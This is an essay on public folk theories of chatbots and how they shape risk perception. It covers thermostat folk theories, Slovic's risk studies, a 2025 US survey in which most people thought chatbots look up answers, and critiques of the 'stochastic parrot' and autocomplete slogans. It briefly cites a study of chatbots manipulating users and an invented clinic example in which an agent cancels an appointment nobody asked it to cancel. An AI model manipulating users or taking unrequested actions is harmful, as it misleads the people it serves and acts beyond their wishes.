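# Public Folk Theories of Language Models and Their Effect on Risk Perception

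## What folk theories are and how they can change judgments of risk

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It uses a language model, a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text. Few people who use or hear about chatbots have studied how they work, but most have some idea of what they are. Some think of a chatbot as large-scale autocomplete. Others think that it looks up stored answers, or that it is a tool without goals, or that it is something like a mind. Researchers call these informal ideas folk theories.

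Folk theories matter to AI safety because what people think a chatbot is may affect what they fear from it and what they would let it do. Whether a theory has this effect is an empirical question, separate from whether the theory is true and how many people hold it. Discussions of public opinion about AI often confuse these questions, as if a common false belief must also be dangerous.

### The thermostat as a valve

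The best-known example of a folk theory comes from *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), for which the anthropologist Willett Kempton interviewed Michigan residents about how they heated their homes. Kempton defines a folk theory as one that a social group shares and that its members pick up from everyday experience or from one another. It counts as a theory because it uses abstractions that apply to many similar situations, allows predictions and guides behaviour. Kempton contrasts folk theories with institutionalized theories, which specialists learn from scientific literature and controlled experiments.

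Kempton found that people hold two theories of the thermostat. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. The furnace runs at one constant rate, so a higher setting makes it run longer but no hotter. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows, like the knob on a gas burner. People who hold the valve theory and come home to a cold house turn the dial well past the temperature they want, to heat the place faster. People who hold the feedback theory see no point in doing that.

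The clearest valve theorist was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties. He called himself ignorant about thermostats and could not give a technical description of one. But when Kempton asked how the device related to the way he used it, Bill produced a complete theory on the spot, comparing the lever to a car's gas pedal. Under further questioning, he worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten the feedback theory and had probably gone back to his old habits.

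How common was the valve theory? Kempton had no national survey and pieced an estimate together. Of 12 people in the focused interviews, 2 gave the theory in full and at least 3 more gave part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 rural houses, 62% of residents said that a cold house would warm up quicker with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on which analogous situations the researchers had asked about first. Kempton concluded that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. The students' answers are a warning for anyone who surveys beliefs about chatbots, since the earlier questions alone nearly doubled the share of apparent valve theorists. (A later British study, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, also found distinct and inaccurate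 ideas of how heating systems work, and could match some of them to Kempton's feedback theory.)

People's theories predict their behaviour less reliably than the valve example suggests. Kempton had automatic records of thermostat settings from 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one house, the setting changed mainly when people woke, came home, ate or went to bed. In another, somebody moved the dial almost every waking hour, over a range from 61 to 85 °F. Kempton attributed the second pattern to the valve theory, but he had not interviewed either household, and he admitted that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same record. Bill believed that a high setting would warm the house faster, but he sometimes avoided one because it felt sinful. On those days, his thermostat settings would have looked like those of someone who held the feedback theory.

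The false theory can also give better advice. Heating engineers regard the valve theory as wrong, and they are right about the mechanism. Yet it correctly implies that a higher setting burns more fuel, so turning the heat down at night saves money. (The true reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its shell.) One woman told Kempton that her husband disagreed. He reasoned from the feedback theory that the furnace would burn more fuel reheating the house and everything in it than they had saved overnight. His theory of the thermostat was better, but he got the practical question wrong because he had no theory of heat loss.

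A closely related term is *mental model*. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the internal simulation of reality that a person runs to predict what an AI system will do and to make decisions about it. A mental model belongs to one person and may concern a single device, whereas a folk theory is an explanation that many people share. The two literatures overlap heavily, and the choice of term matters little. Here, *folk theory* means an informal, often unspoken explanation of how something works that guides what a person expects of it and does with it.

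By this definition, experts have folk theories too. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that "folk" describes the mode of explanation, not the sophistication of the speaker, and that a researcher can hold both an informal account and a technical one. An engineer who could derive a model's training objective may still rely on a slogan when deciding whether to trust its output. *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006) describes an example from outside AI, in which scientists and policy makers drew a general lesson from the stalemate over genetically modified food about how the public reacts to new technology, then used it to plan for nanotechnology. Their theory of the public came from their own working practice.

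### What a chatbot consists of

Judging which parts of a folk theory are right requires some technical knowledge, and Lin gives a minimal account. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually follows. The usual penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the true next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Pretraining searches for weights that make the average penalty small. The resulting model is a lossy compression of patterns in the text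 rather than a table of ready-made replies, though it can reproduce some passages word for word.

Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good responses. They often also use human raters' preferences between answers to make the model more likely to give answers that people judge helpful, harmless or honest. This training changes the same weights that pretraining set, so it alters the model itself rather than just adding a filter. To write a reply, software picks one token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this next-token prediction until the reply is complete.

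However, people interact with a *deployed system*, which is the model together with its instructions, search, memory, tools and filters. Search adds documents to the text that the model receives. Memory can mean the weights, which ordinary use doesn't change; the current conversation, which is available only while it fits into the model's input; or notes and profiles, which the product may store separately and insert into later conversations. Tools let the system act by having software execute certain outputs as commands, such as database queries, and return the results to the model, which uses them to predict the next tokens. An *agent* is a deployed system that takes a series of such actions to complete a task. Each call to the model is still next-token prediction, but someone who knows only this knows little about what an agent can do to, for example, a calendar or a bank account.

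### Why perceived risk is more than a sum

Risk analysts normally assess risk by combining the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) adapts a definition of this kind from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them, so a 1% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10.

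*Perceived risk* is a person's own judgment of how likely and how bad a harm is, as distinct from the actual risk. Studies measure the perceived risk of different things. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) measures how risky people think it is to follow an AI adviser's recommendation, for instance about an investment. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, asked people how risky various future developments in AI would be for them personally. Someone could consistently think the investment advice safe enough and the developments alarming.

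People do not usually make these judgments by multiplying. The psychologist Paul Slovic pioneered the study of how they make them. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a club and a group of experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to nuclear power. The experts' ratings matched annual deaths so closely that the researchers thought the experts simply meant annual deaths by "risk". The lay ratings correlated only moderately with annual deaths. The League members and the students both rated nuclear power the riskiest, while the experts judged it much less risky.

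The researchers then asked for ratings on nine more qualities, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, how well they know it, whether they can control it and how much they dread it. Nuclear power was rated at or near the worst end of the scale on all nine. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk judgments almost perfectly from ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap is to kill, combined with people's own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' judgments. The nine could also be reduced to two underlying factors, which Slovic's review *Perception of risk* (1987) treats as dread and the unknown or unfamiliar.

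Lay people and experts judged risks differently partly because they meant different things by "risk" and partly because they disagreed about facts. It is not irrational to care whether a danger is voluntary. But more than a quarter of respondents also expected at least 100,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, while the official Reactor Safety Study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. A folk theory can affect both what a person thinks might happen and how controllable and strange a hazard seems.

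The same approach seems to suit AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) treats AI as a typical example of a hazard that is very new and seems hard to control. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts to each rate 15 of 71 short scenarios about AI's future. The experts rated the developments as more likely and less risky than the public did, so their lower risk ratings can't come from doubt that AI will get that far. They must expect less harm from the same developments or mind the harm less, but we can't tell which from the ratings.

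To find out what lies behind such a gap, researchers have to ask people how they think the hazard works. The mental models method is designed to do this, and Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues describe it in detail in *Risk Communication*. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023) divides it into five steps. Researchers first identify the science relevant to the decision people face. They then diagram the causes and outcomes to make an expert model, interview members of the audience with open-ended questions, compare the answers with the diagram, and write and test a message that fills the gaps in the audience's understanding.

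The interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, found that people thought of it as a lasting contaminant, like waste at a toxic dump, although a householder can readily fix the problem. A campaign that only told people how dangerous radon is would not have corrected this belief. The comparison can also show what experts have overlooked. In Kenya, specialists who wanted poultry carcasses dipped in disinfectant had not realised that shoppers would avoid the meat for fear of the chemicals.

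### From a theory to a judgment

A folk theory of chatbots shapes a person's judgment of risk through their answers to roughly six questions. Hardly anyone asks themselves these questions in order, but a view about AI risk usually includes some answer to each.

1. What is it? Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 until it produced nonsense. Those with a computing background or long experience of such models took the nonsense for an error. Novices took it for the model acting on its own, and for some participants a polite helper turned into something alien or hostile.
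2. What can it do? Someone who believes in a look-up service expects answers as good as the source they come from. Someone who believes in autocomplete expects fluent sentences and a fair number of mistakes.
3. What might it do unasked? An error is over once somebody has noticed it. A machine that acts on its own might do something else next, which is why the novices' reading is the more frightening one.
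4. Who controls it? *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, reports that users' folk theories affected whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves. Courts face the question too. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the idea that the chatbot could bear separate responsibility.
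5. How bad would that be? Here dread and unfamiliarity come in, along with plain estimates of damage.
6. What should people allow? This covers both private decisions, such as whether to let a chatbot read one's email, and support for laws.

The evidence for the separate steps is uneven. Rapp and colleagues' interviews link the first question to the third and to fear, but they involved only 20 people and an old model. The experienced users also differed from the novices in more than their theory, and familiarity alone might have kept them calm. People may also lack the facts they need to judge control. Li and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans and found that many knew about failures that show up in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but far fewer knew about failures that begin with the developers, such as problematic data collection.

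A change at one step of the path may also not carry through to the next. When Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as autonomous, their participants saw AI in general as more of a threat, but their policy preferences did not change. A study that stops at the fifth question therefore cannot assume an answer to the sixth. Inferring behaviour from belief has the same problem, as the example of Bill and his thermostat shows.

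An invented example shows how much the first question can matter. A clinic lets a chatbot answer 1,000 patient questions a month. Ana, who works there, thinks of the chatbot as something like a very well-read colleague and expects 0.1% of its answers to be wrong, or 1 a month. Her colleague Ben thinks of it as autocomplete and expects 5% to be wrong, or 50 a month. Suppose they agree that one wrong answer in ten harms a patient. Then, even if they care equally about patients, Ana expects one harmed patient every ten months and Ben expects five every month.

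Now the clinic connects the chatbot to its booking and prescription systems, and 200 of the 1,000 messages end in some action. Ben's forecast does not change, because he thinks autocomplete has no goals and so will do nothing that nobody asked for. Ana thinks that even a well-read colleague sometimes acts on its own ideas. She puts the chance at 2% for each action, so she expects 4 unasked actions a month. Ben, who worried far more than Ana about wrong answers, now worries less than she does about a system that can act. A survey that asked them both how concerned they were about AI in the clinic would not show that they worry about different risks.

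Ben has also made a mistake by his own reasoning. If the model's text is wrong 5% of the time, and the software now executes some of that text as commands, he should expect about 5% of the 200 actions to be wrong, or 10 a month, which is more than Ana fears. The model doesn't need a wish or a plan to cause these errors. For example, a patient asks whether to fast before Thursday's blood test and mentions that she may be away, the model produces a cancellation command, and the software cancels the appointment. Ben's account of the model was roughly right, but he left out the system it was deployed in, much as the husband in Michigan left out the walls of his house. Ana saw that such actions could happen, though her reason for expecting them was doubtful. The harm may also differ, because a patient can question a wrong answer or ring the clinic about it, but a cancelled prescription may take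 effect before anyone has looked at it.

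## A 2025 US survey in which most people did not choose next-word prediction

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it answers a question. Only 28% chose "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". The most common answer, at 45%, was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21% thought the system follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply.

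The *look-up theory* is the belief that a chatbot finds a stored answer and returns it. The institute mainly analyzed attitudes to AI, but it also released the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an essay on the education researcher Punya Mishra's website, reports respondents' answers about how AI works.

Most people (86%) knew that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text, and the wrong options (playing video games, controlling robots, managing spreadsheets) drew 4% or 5% each. Fewer knew how it learned to write. The best answer, that it had read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles, was chosen by 39%, while 33% thought that programmers had written down rules for writing and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. About half (51%) knew that "hallucination", the usual term for a model presenting invented statements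 as fact, means making things up, while 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that it gets overwhelmed by too many questions.

These answers do not fit together into one theory. Somebody has to fill a database of exact answers, but only 23% thought that people had typed the answers in. So at least 22 of the 45 percentage points for look-up came from people who thought that the system had learned in some other way. Perhaps they imagine a machine that has read a library and now fetches passages from it. Similarly, at least 11% of adults knew that the system had learned by reading and still did not choose next-word guessing. Knowing where the training data came from evidently doesn't tell people what the system does with it. (The 23% were not completely wrong, either, since developers do train models on example answers after pretraining.)

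### Sampling error and guessing

The survey's margin of error is ±3.2 percentage points, which is wide for 2,301 people. For a share near 50%, the 95% margin of a simple random sample of *n* people is about 0.98/√*n*, so 2,301 people should give about ±2.0 points. A margin of 3.2 points implies *n* = (0.98/0.032)², so the survey is only as precise as a simple random sample of roughly 940 people, smaller than the actual sample by a factor of nearly 2.5. Weighting probably explains the difference. Pollsters count some people's answers more heavily to make the sample resemble the population, and the more unequal the weights, the less precise the result. By comparison, the Annenberg Public Policy Center gives a factor of 1.67 for its AI poll of June and July 2026, which makes its 1,320 respondents equivalent to about 790 people drawn at random.

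More respondents chose look-up than next-word guessing, by a gap of 17 percentage points. The margin of error for that gap is about ±5.4 points, wider than the margin for a single share, so a sample of 940 people is enough to show the difference.

The sample is much weaker for comparing users with non-users. Non-users did slightly better than users on the hallucination question, 52% to 49%, which the essay calls surprising. But only about 30% of respondents used chatbots even sometimes. If weighting reduced precision as much in this group as it did overall, the group's margin of error is nearly ±6 points, so the three-point gap is not good evidence of a real difference. The data do show that regular use had not taught most people the mechanism. Among regular users, 27% chose next-word guessing and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample.

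*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2025. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the 30% in the Searchlight survey, and the two surveys must have differed in their wording or their samples. Including more users in the Searchlight sample would barely change the 45% result, because users answered the mechanism question much like everyone else.

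A bigger problem is that some people guess. The 6% who chose the human writer give a rough way to correct for this. Suppose nobody believes a person types out every reply, so everyone who chose this answer was guessing or clicking carelessly. If guessers spread evenly over the four options, another 6% guessed each of the other three answers, and 24% of the sample was guessing.

| Answer | Chosen by | After subtracting 6 points | Share of the remaining 76% |
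|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | 39% | 51% |
| Guesses the next words | 28% | 22% | 29% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| A human writes each answer | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The correction looks about the right size. Each of the silly options in the easy question about what chatbots do also got 4% or 5%, and the share choosing the human writer, 6%, hardly varied between demographic groups, as one would expect from careless clicking.

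The assumption that people guess evenly is less secure. Someone who has no idea how a chatbot works may still rule out the human writer and pick among the other three answers, and we can't tell from the 6% how many people did that. In the extreme case, nobody believes in the script either, so its remaining 15 points are all guesses, and subtracting 15 points from each of the other two answers leaves 24% for look-up and only 7% for next-word guessing. So if people guess evenly, the share who really believe in look-up could be anywhere from 24% to 45%. Look-up stays 17 points ahead of next-word guessing across that range, because evenly spread guesses add the same amount to both answers.

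Uneven guessing could change the order of the answers, and the wording may have encouraged it, because "looking up the exact answer" sounds like what a competent machine would do, while "guessing" sounds like an insult, especially to someone who recently got a good answer from a chatbot. Wording such as "working out which words should come next" might have produced a different result, but the survey did not test it.

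Respondents also couldn't easily say they didn't know, since the four shares add up to 100% and leave no room for that answer. A fair number of people choose it when pollsters offer it. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 16% of the 353 people surveyed in September 2025 were not sure whether their main AI assistant has intentions. In YouGov (2026), between 8% and 13% answered "not sure" when asked how far they trust AI to do various things, which takes less knowledge to answer than how AI works. Some of the 45% may have held a theory of chatbots only while answering the question, much as Bill had no account of his thermostat until an interviewer asked for one.

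### When a chatbot really does look things up

The survey counts look-up as a wrong answer, but it is now partly right for many products. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and search engines built on language models, increasingly provide clickable sources. Someone who has seen links beneath an answer has good reason to say that the chatbot looked something up.

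The words "exact answer" are mistaken because the search finds documents, and the model then writes a new text that may misreport them or add claims that none of them contains. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of such search engines, which found that their responses often contained inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. A person who thinks the system copies out what it finds would not expect these errors.

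The question also doesn't distinguish the model, which predicts the next words, from the deployed system, which may look things up. A respondent who understood both would have had to decide which the pollster meant. Without an option such as "finds documents and then writes its own answer", the results don't show how many of the 45% had a reasonable idea of the whole product and how many wrongly imagined a store of finished replies.

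The chat interface may also help explain why regular users did no better. According to *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025), using a system brings people's ideas of it closer to what it can do only if the interaction is transparent enough. A chat window shows the question, the answer and perhaps some links, but not the probabilities of the next token. Everything users see is consistent with the system looking up answers, and the links suggest that it does.

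AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia*, surveyed 330 Saudis and found that those who used generative AI tools more often rated their own understanding higher (a rank correlation of 0.41). Use remained the strongest predictor after the researchers adjusted for education, field of study and other factors. Together with the American result, this suggests that people who use chatbots more become more confident that they understand them without learning how they work. But the two surveys took place in different countries and measured different things, and the Saudi respondents were volunteers recruited through social media and brochures.

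The Saudi study is also the closest thing to a national survey outside the United States of how people think language models work. Its results on understanding are self-ratings, in which 39% called their technical understanding low or very low, so we cannot tell from them how many Saudis hold the look-up theory. In Britain, the consumer organisation Which? asked in September 2025 what people use AI search tools for. Of those who used them in their personal lives, 55% did so to seek knowledge or advice and 48% for general information. People could use a reference library for the same purposes, but using a chatbot this way doesn't mean they think it works like one. There is no good basis for extending the American figure of 45% to other countries.

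### Explanations in people's own words

Interviews and focus groups avoid the problem of giving people answers to choose from, but they cannot show how common a theory is. In Li, Kim and Lou's *Into the black box* (2026), focus groups discussed how chatbots work. Participants' folk theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how it uses that knowledge, what the chatbot is like, and what to expect of it. People built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own chats, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. The theories shaped how they used the chatbots.

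This suggests that people might arrive at the look-up theory without being taught it, by comparing language models to the search engines they have used for decades. In both, they type a question into a box and get an answer. The script theory may likewise come from experience with customer-service bots, many of which chose from prewritten replies.

People describe the theory in more detail in their own words than the survey captures. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an early interview study of ChatGPT users, found three ideas of how it produces a response. Some people thought of it as magic. Others thought of it as a "super searcher", and one described it looking for keywords, searching a database and then perhaps combining the results into an answer. The third idea was that a single trained model generates the response, and everyone who held it had a technical background. The super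 searcher puts an answer together from pieces instead of returning an exact stored one. People who think this way might choose the database option in a survey because it comes closest, although their theory allows for mistakes in combining the pieces.

People can also combine the look-up theory with a more human-like view of chatbots. For *Where Information Comes From*, the news research organisation CNTI interviewed people in the United States and India who follow the news and use chatbots at least weekly. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information stored by humans. But many interviewees also talked about what chatbots know, understand or think, and they often assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the sources it linked to. These interviewees seem to have imagined a system that both looks up information and understands it, a combination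 that a survey would miss if it made people choose one mechanism.

People may not have one theory for all chatbots. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 Americans go through most of a hotel booking with Google's Gemini and again with ChatGPT, then draw where their data had gone. The drawings show where people think their data goes, rather than how they think a chatbot produces text, but they differed between the two products. All 21 people drew ChatGPT, which used the travel company Expedia's service, as an agent that passes their details directly to the booking service. Nine drew Gemini the same way. The other twelve split evenly between three other pictures of Gemini: a key player that deals with Google, a window onto Google, or simply Google itself. The researchers think the Expedia logo made the difference because it showed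 people where their data was going, while Google's own hotel service blended into the rest of Google.

Wang and colleagues also report a link between these mental models and worry about privacy. Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, and only five had any about ChatGPT. However, the results for individual participants suggest that worry depended more on the product than on the mental model. Nine people held the agent model of both chatbots, but eight of them were concerned about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT.

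The interviews suggest other reasons for the difference. One participant refused to give Gemini payment details because of Google's record on privacy, while another was happy to because Google was familiar. The two bookings also ended differently. ChatGPT sent people to Expedia to finish, and six participants noted that it had not asked them for anything sensitive. The theory that the chatbot and Google are the same thing affects risk perception by carrying over whatever a person already thinks of Google, so it can make one person more worried and another less.

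### Does the look-up theory make people too trusting?

The usual worry about the look-up theory is that it makes people trust chatbots too much. *How do people think AI works?* argues that this is likely when someone thinks AI looks up verified facts, and that this misconception may be at the root of many problems with AI misinformation. This is a reasonable guess, but the results do not test it. The essay reports which mechanism people chose, but not whether those who chose the database trusted chatbots more than those who chose next-word guessing. The essay also added the word "verified". Respondents only chose a database, and people know that databases can contain mistakes.

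Other polls put some limits on the guess. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that only 21% of Americans think they can trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, much the same as a year earlier. Even if all of them held the look-up theory, 24% of adults would hold it without that much trust, which is more than half of the 45% look-up share. With the corrected share of 39%, the proportion would still be nearly half. So many people who hold the look-up theory do not treat chatbots as reliable most of the time.

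This reasoning applies only to fairly strong trust. When YouGov asked Americans the same spring how much they trust AI to provide accurate information, 47% answered a great deal or a fair amount, so everyone who holds the look-up theory could be in that group. But only 10% said a great deal. The Pew Research Center found the same pattern for AI summaries in search results. Of those who had seen the summaries, 53% had at least some trust in the information, and 6% trusted it a lot. The look-up theory could make people moderately trusting, but testing that would require a survey that asked the same people about both the theory and their trust.

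The theory need not produce much trust, because someone who thinks the internet is full of rubbish will expect rubbish from a machine that fetches things from it. The theory is a better guide to what kind of error people will expect. A database can be out of date, incomplete or contain false entries, but it doesn't make up entries.

For example, suppose someone asks a chatbot without web search to recommend a book on the history of her village, and no such book exists. A catalogue search would find nothing. A language model may instead produce a plausible title and author, because titles and authors of that sort often follow such requests in its training text. Even if she distrusts the internet, she might be fooled, because she would question the book's quality without doubting that it exists.

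The behaviour of CNTI's interviewees fits this prediction well. One of their main concerns was that a chatbot might use outdated or partial information. They judged an answer by the reputation of the sites it linked to and seldom opened the links, since most assumed that the text would match them. Some told the chatbot to use only "verified" references. These precautions make sense for a look-up service whose only weakness is its sources, but they would not catch an invented claim with a respectable link beside it. Interviewees checked more when an answer contradicted what they believed or when the stakes were high. However, CNTI recruited news followers for a study of news habits, and did not compare people who think of chatbots as look-up services with anyone else.

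Americans do think about false answers from AI. The essay's heading for its hallucination result is that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but the question tested whether people knew a piece of jargon. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a recipe may never have heard it called a hallucination. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), inaccurate information was one of the main reasons Americans gave in their own words for thinking AI unsafe. The Pew Research Center reports that about half of those who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate. These people know that chatbots get things wrong, but none of these polls measured how many know that this can happen without a faulty source.

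There is little evidence on what people do with chatbots' answers. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, only 12 cross-checked what the chatbot told them and only 30 followed its advice, both lower rates than for search engines and health websites. Perhaps some didn't check because they never meant to act on the answer, so the low rate of checking may not show too much trust. Respondents rated chatbots about as trustworthy as other sources, so their stated trust would not have predicted that they followed chatbots less.

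Kim and colleagues found that adding clickable sources to a chatbot's answers made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with responses from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with sources. Explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. The result for sources is evidence against the idea that looking like a look-up service makes a chatbot more dangerous, because if it did, links should have made people rely more on wrong answers.

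So the links helped, at least for people whose task was to get the answer right. Participants could open a source and see whether it supported the answer. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on such links, and CNTI's interviewees rarely did either. One American interviewee said there was no need to check an answer because "you can always double check if you want to".

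## "Just autocomplete" and "stochastic parrots"

Only 28% of the Americans in the Searchlight survey thought that a chatbot guesses the next words, but people who write about AI often describe it that way, calling it "spicy autocomplete", a "word guessing program" or a "stochastic parrot". These slogans usually express a *deflationary theory*, the view that a model is much less than it seems. An *anthropomorphic theory* is the view that a model has a human-like mind, feelings or wishes. In *The Mirror and the Black Box*, Mishra (2026) describes a collection of dozens of metaphors for generative AI, from "calculator for words" to the golem and Frankenstein, and thinks that no earlier technology has attracted such a wide range.

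### Where the slogans came from

Before ChatGPT existed, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models were becoming too big and gave several reasons to think so. Training the models used a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change were the least likely to benefit from them. The training text came from the web, which over-represents some groups and their prejudices, and there was too much of it to document. Researchers were also focusing on beating tests of language understanding with models that, in the authors' view, understood nothing.

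Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because language pairs forms, such as strings of letters, with meanings, and the training text contains only the forms. They concluded that a model stitches forms together "without any reference to meaning". People, however, interpret any text, including a machine's, by imagining somebody who meant something by it. Bender and colleagues thought this dangerous because fluent text that nobody meant could spread prejudice, fill extremist message boards with invented sympathisers, or hide mistakes in translation. Mistranslation had already done harm when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation program turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

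In an October 2024 interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), the linguist Emily Bender looked back at the metaphor. She said that she and her co-authors had felt unsure about that part of the paper because in late 2020 people mostly used language models as components of other software, such as transcription programs, and seldom to write text. She thought the verb "to parrot" was a better source for the metaphor than the bird. The word "stochastic", which means random but following a probability distribution, was meant to show that the repetition is not verbatim, though she admitted that people don't really know the word.

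By then the phrase had spread beyond the paper. The American Dialect Society had made it the AI-related word of the year for 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot too, and people were using it as an insult. When the interviewers asked Bender whether she was a pirate queen proud of her parrot or an ornithologist trying to recapture an invasive species, she chose the pirate queen.

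The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had a narrower purpose in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), which begins with a photocopier in Germany that labelled all three rooms on a floor plan as 14.13 square metres, although two of them measured 21.11 and 17.42. To save space, the copier stored a single copy of any parts of an image that looked alike, so it printed wrong numbers that were sharp and readable instead of blurred. Chiang thinks of ChatGPT as a similar compression of the web. If a program discards 99% of a text and then reconstructs it, much of the result will be invented, and good grammar will make the inventions hard to notice. The analogy explains invented facts, which the look-up theory does not. Chiang also said it would no longer apply once models could write text good enough to train new models on.

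In 2024, three researchers at the University of Glasgow called ChatGPT's output "bullshit", a term they took from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, according to Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. In Frankfurt's sense, bullshit need not be false. Unlike a liar, who misrepresents the facts, a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. That requires an intention, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) confirm in *Correction*, a published correction to their paper, that they are not confident chatbots have intentions. That leaves the weaker claim that a chatbot produces text without regard to whether it is true. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, replied that models can bullshit, by answering a factual question without first assessing the answer, but that with suitable guardrails they need not. If so, how much a model bullshits depends on how its developers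 built it.

Lin argues that phrases like these become folk theories when people take them out of their original scope and reuse them as general accounts of what models are. People repeat "stochastic parrot" without the argument about readers, "blurry JPEG" without Chiang's condition for giving up the comparison, and "bullshit" without Frankfurt's definition. *Beyond the Hype*, a list of ten misconceptions on a Springer Nature website for researchers, presents a contested philosophical position as a technical fact when it lists human-like understanding as a "myth" and gives the "reality" as models recognising and interpolating patterns without genuine comprehension.

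### From prediction to harmlessness

When people use "just autocomplete" to dismiss a worry about AI, the slogan stands in for an argument that they rarely write out. It seems to go like this:

1. A language model predicts the next token.
2. Anything that predicts the next token can only repeat patterns from its training text.
3. So a language model cannot do anything new.
4. So it cannot do anything dangerous.

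Language models do predict tokens, although some critics of the slogan deny it. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in The Argument, attacks an article in *The Atlantic* that described models as making statistically informed guesses about words. The columnist installed the pretrained GPT-2 on a laptop and asked it who was president in 1880. The model continued the question with made-up political history instead of answering it. ChatGPT answers such questions because its developers trained it further to follow instructions, and the columnist concludes that it is not simply a next-token predictor.

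A reader correctly objected in the comments that the later training only shifts the probabilities. (GPT-2 is also a very weak model, as the columnist admits, so the comparison exaggerates how much the later training adds.) But "predicts" means something different after that training. After pretraining, the probabilities are forecasts of how a text from the web would continue. After training on instructions and human preferences, they determine what the system will write rather than forecast any existing text, and the developers have adjusted them until people approve of the result.

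Chiang's essay contains a good reason to doubt that a predictor can only repeat patterns. The best way to compress a file of a million sums would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which would also get every other sum right. The same reasoning applies to prediction. There are 8.1 billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers for addition, far too many for a model to have seen them all, and the answer can be any of about 180,000 numbers. A model that had merely memorized sums, and guessed evenly on new ones, would give the right answer a probability of 1 in 180,000. Its penalty, −log *p*, would be about 12.1, while a model that could add would have a penalty near zero. The training objective rewards accurate prediction however the model achieves it, so pretraining favours learning to add, provided that the search for weights finds a way.

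Chiang reports that GPT-3 almost always got arithmetic right with two-digit numbers but only 10% of the time with five-digit ones, and that its mistakes suggested it wasn't carrying the 1. This was a good reason to doubt that GPT-3 had learned arithmetic, but another predictor might learn to carry. GPT-3 also wasn't reciting stored sums, because, as Chiang notes, few web pages contain "245 + 821". So even GPT-3 did more than repeat patterns, if a "pattern" is a string of words. If patterns include rules such as carrying the 1, the claim that models only repeat patterns may well be true, but it rules out little that a model might do.

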